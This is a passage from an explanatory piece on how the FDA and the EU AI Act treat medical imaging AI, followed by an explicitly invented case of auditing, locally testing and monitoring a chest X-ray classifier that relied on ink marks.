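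Explanations have a small part in this. The developer should describe any display that users can switch on or off, and heatmaps are given as an example. The sections on model description and validation contain no recommendation to identify critical filters. For tools that help doctors read images, the main evidence is usually a study of doctors working with and without the tool. Such a study measures the decisions that matter, but it won't show how doctors respond to a failure that is absent from its test cases.

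The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, but most of these requirements do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses of AI and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The law firm Taylor Wessing concludes that AI-enabled medical devices remain in the high-risk category. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) could change this, because it would amend the Act's list of product laws.

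A system already on sale before the relevant date has to meet the requirements only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An X-ray classifier released in early 2028 could therefore be exempt for years. A major repair might end that exemption, which gives a developer a reason not to fix a known weakness.

The 2026 regulation also covers aviation. When the EU writes detailed rules for AI safety components in aircraft, it must take into account the AI Act's core requirements on matters such as data, transparency and human oversight.

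| Rules | Explanations | Testing for the place of use | Monitoring after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA draft guidance | Describe any heatmaps, and state known limitations | Outside test sites, with results by site and equipment | Recommended, but the FDA generally does not require a plan for devices similar to one already on sale |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Users must be able to interpret the output | Data must suit the setting where people will use the system | The provider must run a monitoring system, and the organisation using the AI must watch how it performs |
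| EU aviation law | Future rules must take the AI Act's transparency requirements into account | The same applies to its data requirements | The AI Act's monitoring article is not among the requirements carried over, though aviation has safety reporting rules of its own |

The 2026 regulation treats machinery differently by requiring future machinery rules to reflect the AI Act's core requirements and its articles on monitoring and on reporting serious incidents.

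Regulators also have to deal with repairs. In its draft, the FDA asks developers to explain any difference between the version they tested and the version they release. The agency's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), covers updates that a developer describes in advance. If the agency approves the plan, the developer can make those changes without a new application. The plan would be a good place to commit to a new audit after each retraining.

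None of these rules requires testing a classifier on a hospital's own films before the hospital buys it. Testing at three outside sites is much better than testing at one, but a fourth hospital may still differ from all three.

### A hypothetical case, from finding to decision

The hospital, the classifier and all the figures in this example are invented. A developer wants to sell a chest X-ray classifier to a hospital where nobody writes on the films. In the training data, doctors had often marked the films of sick patients.

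Heatmaps highlight ink on the films, so the auditor edits some of them. Drawing ink changes 90 per cent of the classifier's "healthy" answers to "disease", while drawing a grey smudge changes only 5 per cent. On 200 marked films of sick patients, the classifier detects disease in 190 with the ink in place and 130 with it erased. The auditor concludes that the classifier relies on the ink and would miss about 35 per cent of sick patients at the new hospital, compared with 5 per cent on marked films, which justifies withholding the classifier.

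To repair the model, the developer erases the ink from the training films and retrains. Drawing ink on films now changes only 2 per cent of the "healthy" answers. A new search for other shortcuts finds nothing, which is reassuring about visible cues but is little evidence about contrast or sharpness.

The hospital runs a local test of the classifier for a month on 1,000 films, without showing staff its answers. Radiologists read every film as usual. The hospital has decided beforehand that the whole confidence interval for the share of sick patients the classifier finds must stay above 80 per cent. It has also decided to check the results separately for patients X-rayed standing and patients X-rayed in bed.

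| Films | Sick patients | Found by the classifier | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 70 | 69 (99%) | 92–100% |
| In bed | 30 | 21 (70%) | 52–83% |
| All | 100 | 90 (90%) | 83–94% |

The classifier passes overall but fails for patients in bed, and nobody knows why. The portable X-ray machine may produce blurrier films, or tubes and wires may cause the errors. The hospital can decide without knowing the cause, because staff always know which patients are in bed. It uses the classifier only for standing patients and sends the bedside films to the developer for further work.

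The size of the test mattered. If it had included only 20 sick patients and the classifier had found 18, the overall share found would still have been 90 per cent, but the interval would have run from 70 to 97 per cent, and the hospital could not have approved anything.

**Monitoring.** The hospital has about 900 standing films a month, and the classifier flags 110 of them, 69 from sick patients and 41 from healthy ones. Suppose a new X-ray machine later lowers the share of sick patients the classifier finds to 70 per cent. The classifier would then flag about 90 films a month, and staff might put the drop down to chance. The 21 missed patients would be among the 810 unflagged films, so checking the flagged films more carefully would not find them. If radiologists read 100 of the unflagged films at random each month, they would have a 94 per cent chance of finding at least one missed patient,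 compared with 13 per cent when the classifier was missing only one. A single missed patient could still be bad luck, so the hospital would read more unflagged films before deciding whether to switch the classifier off.
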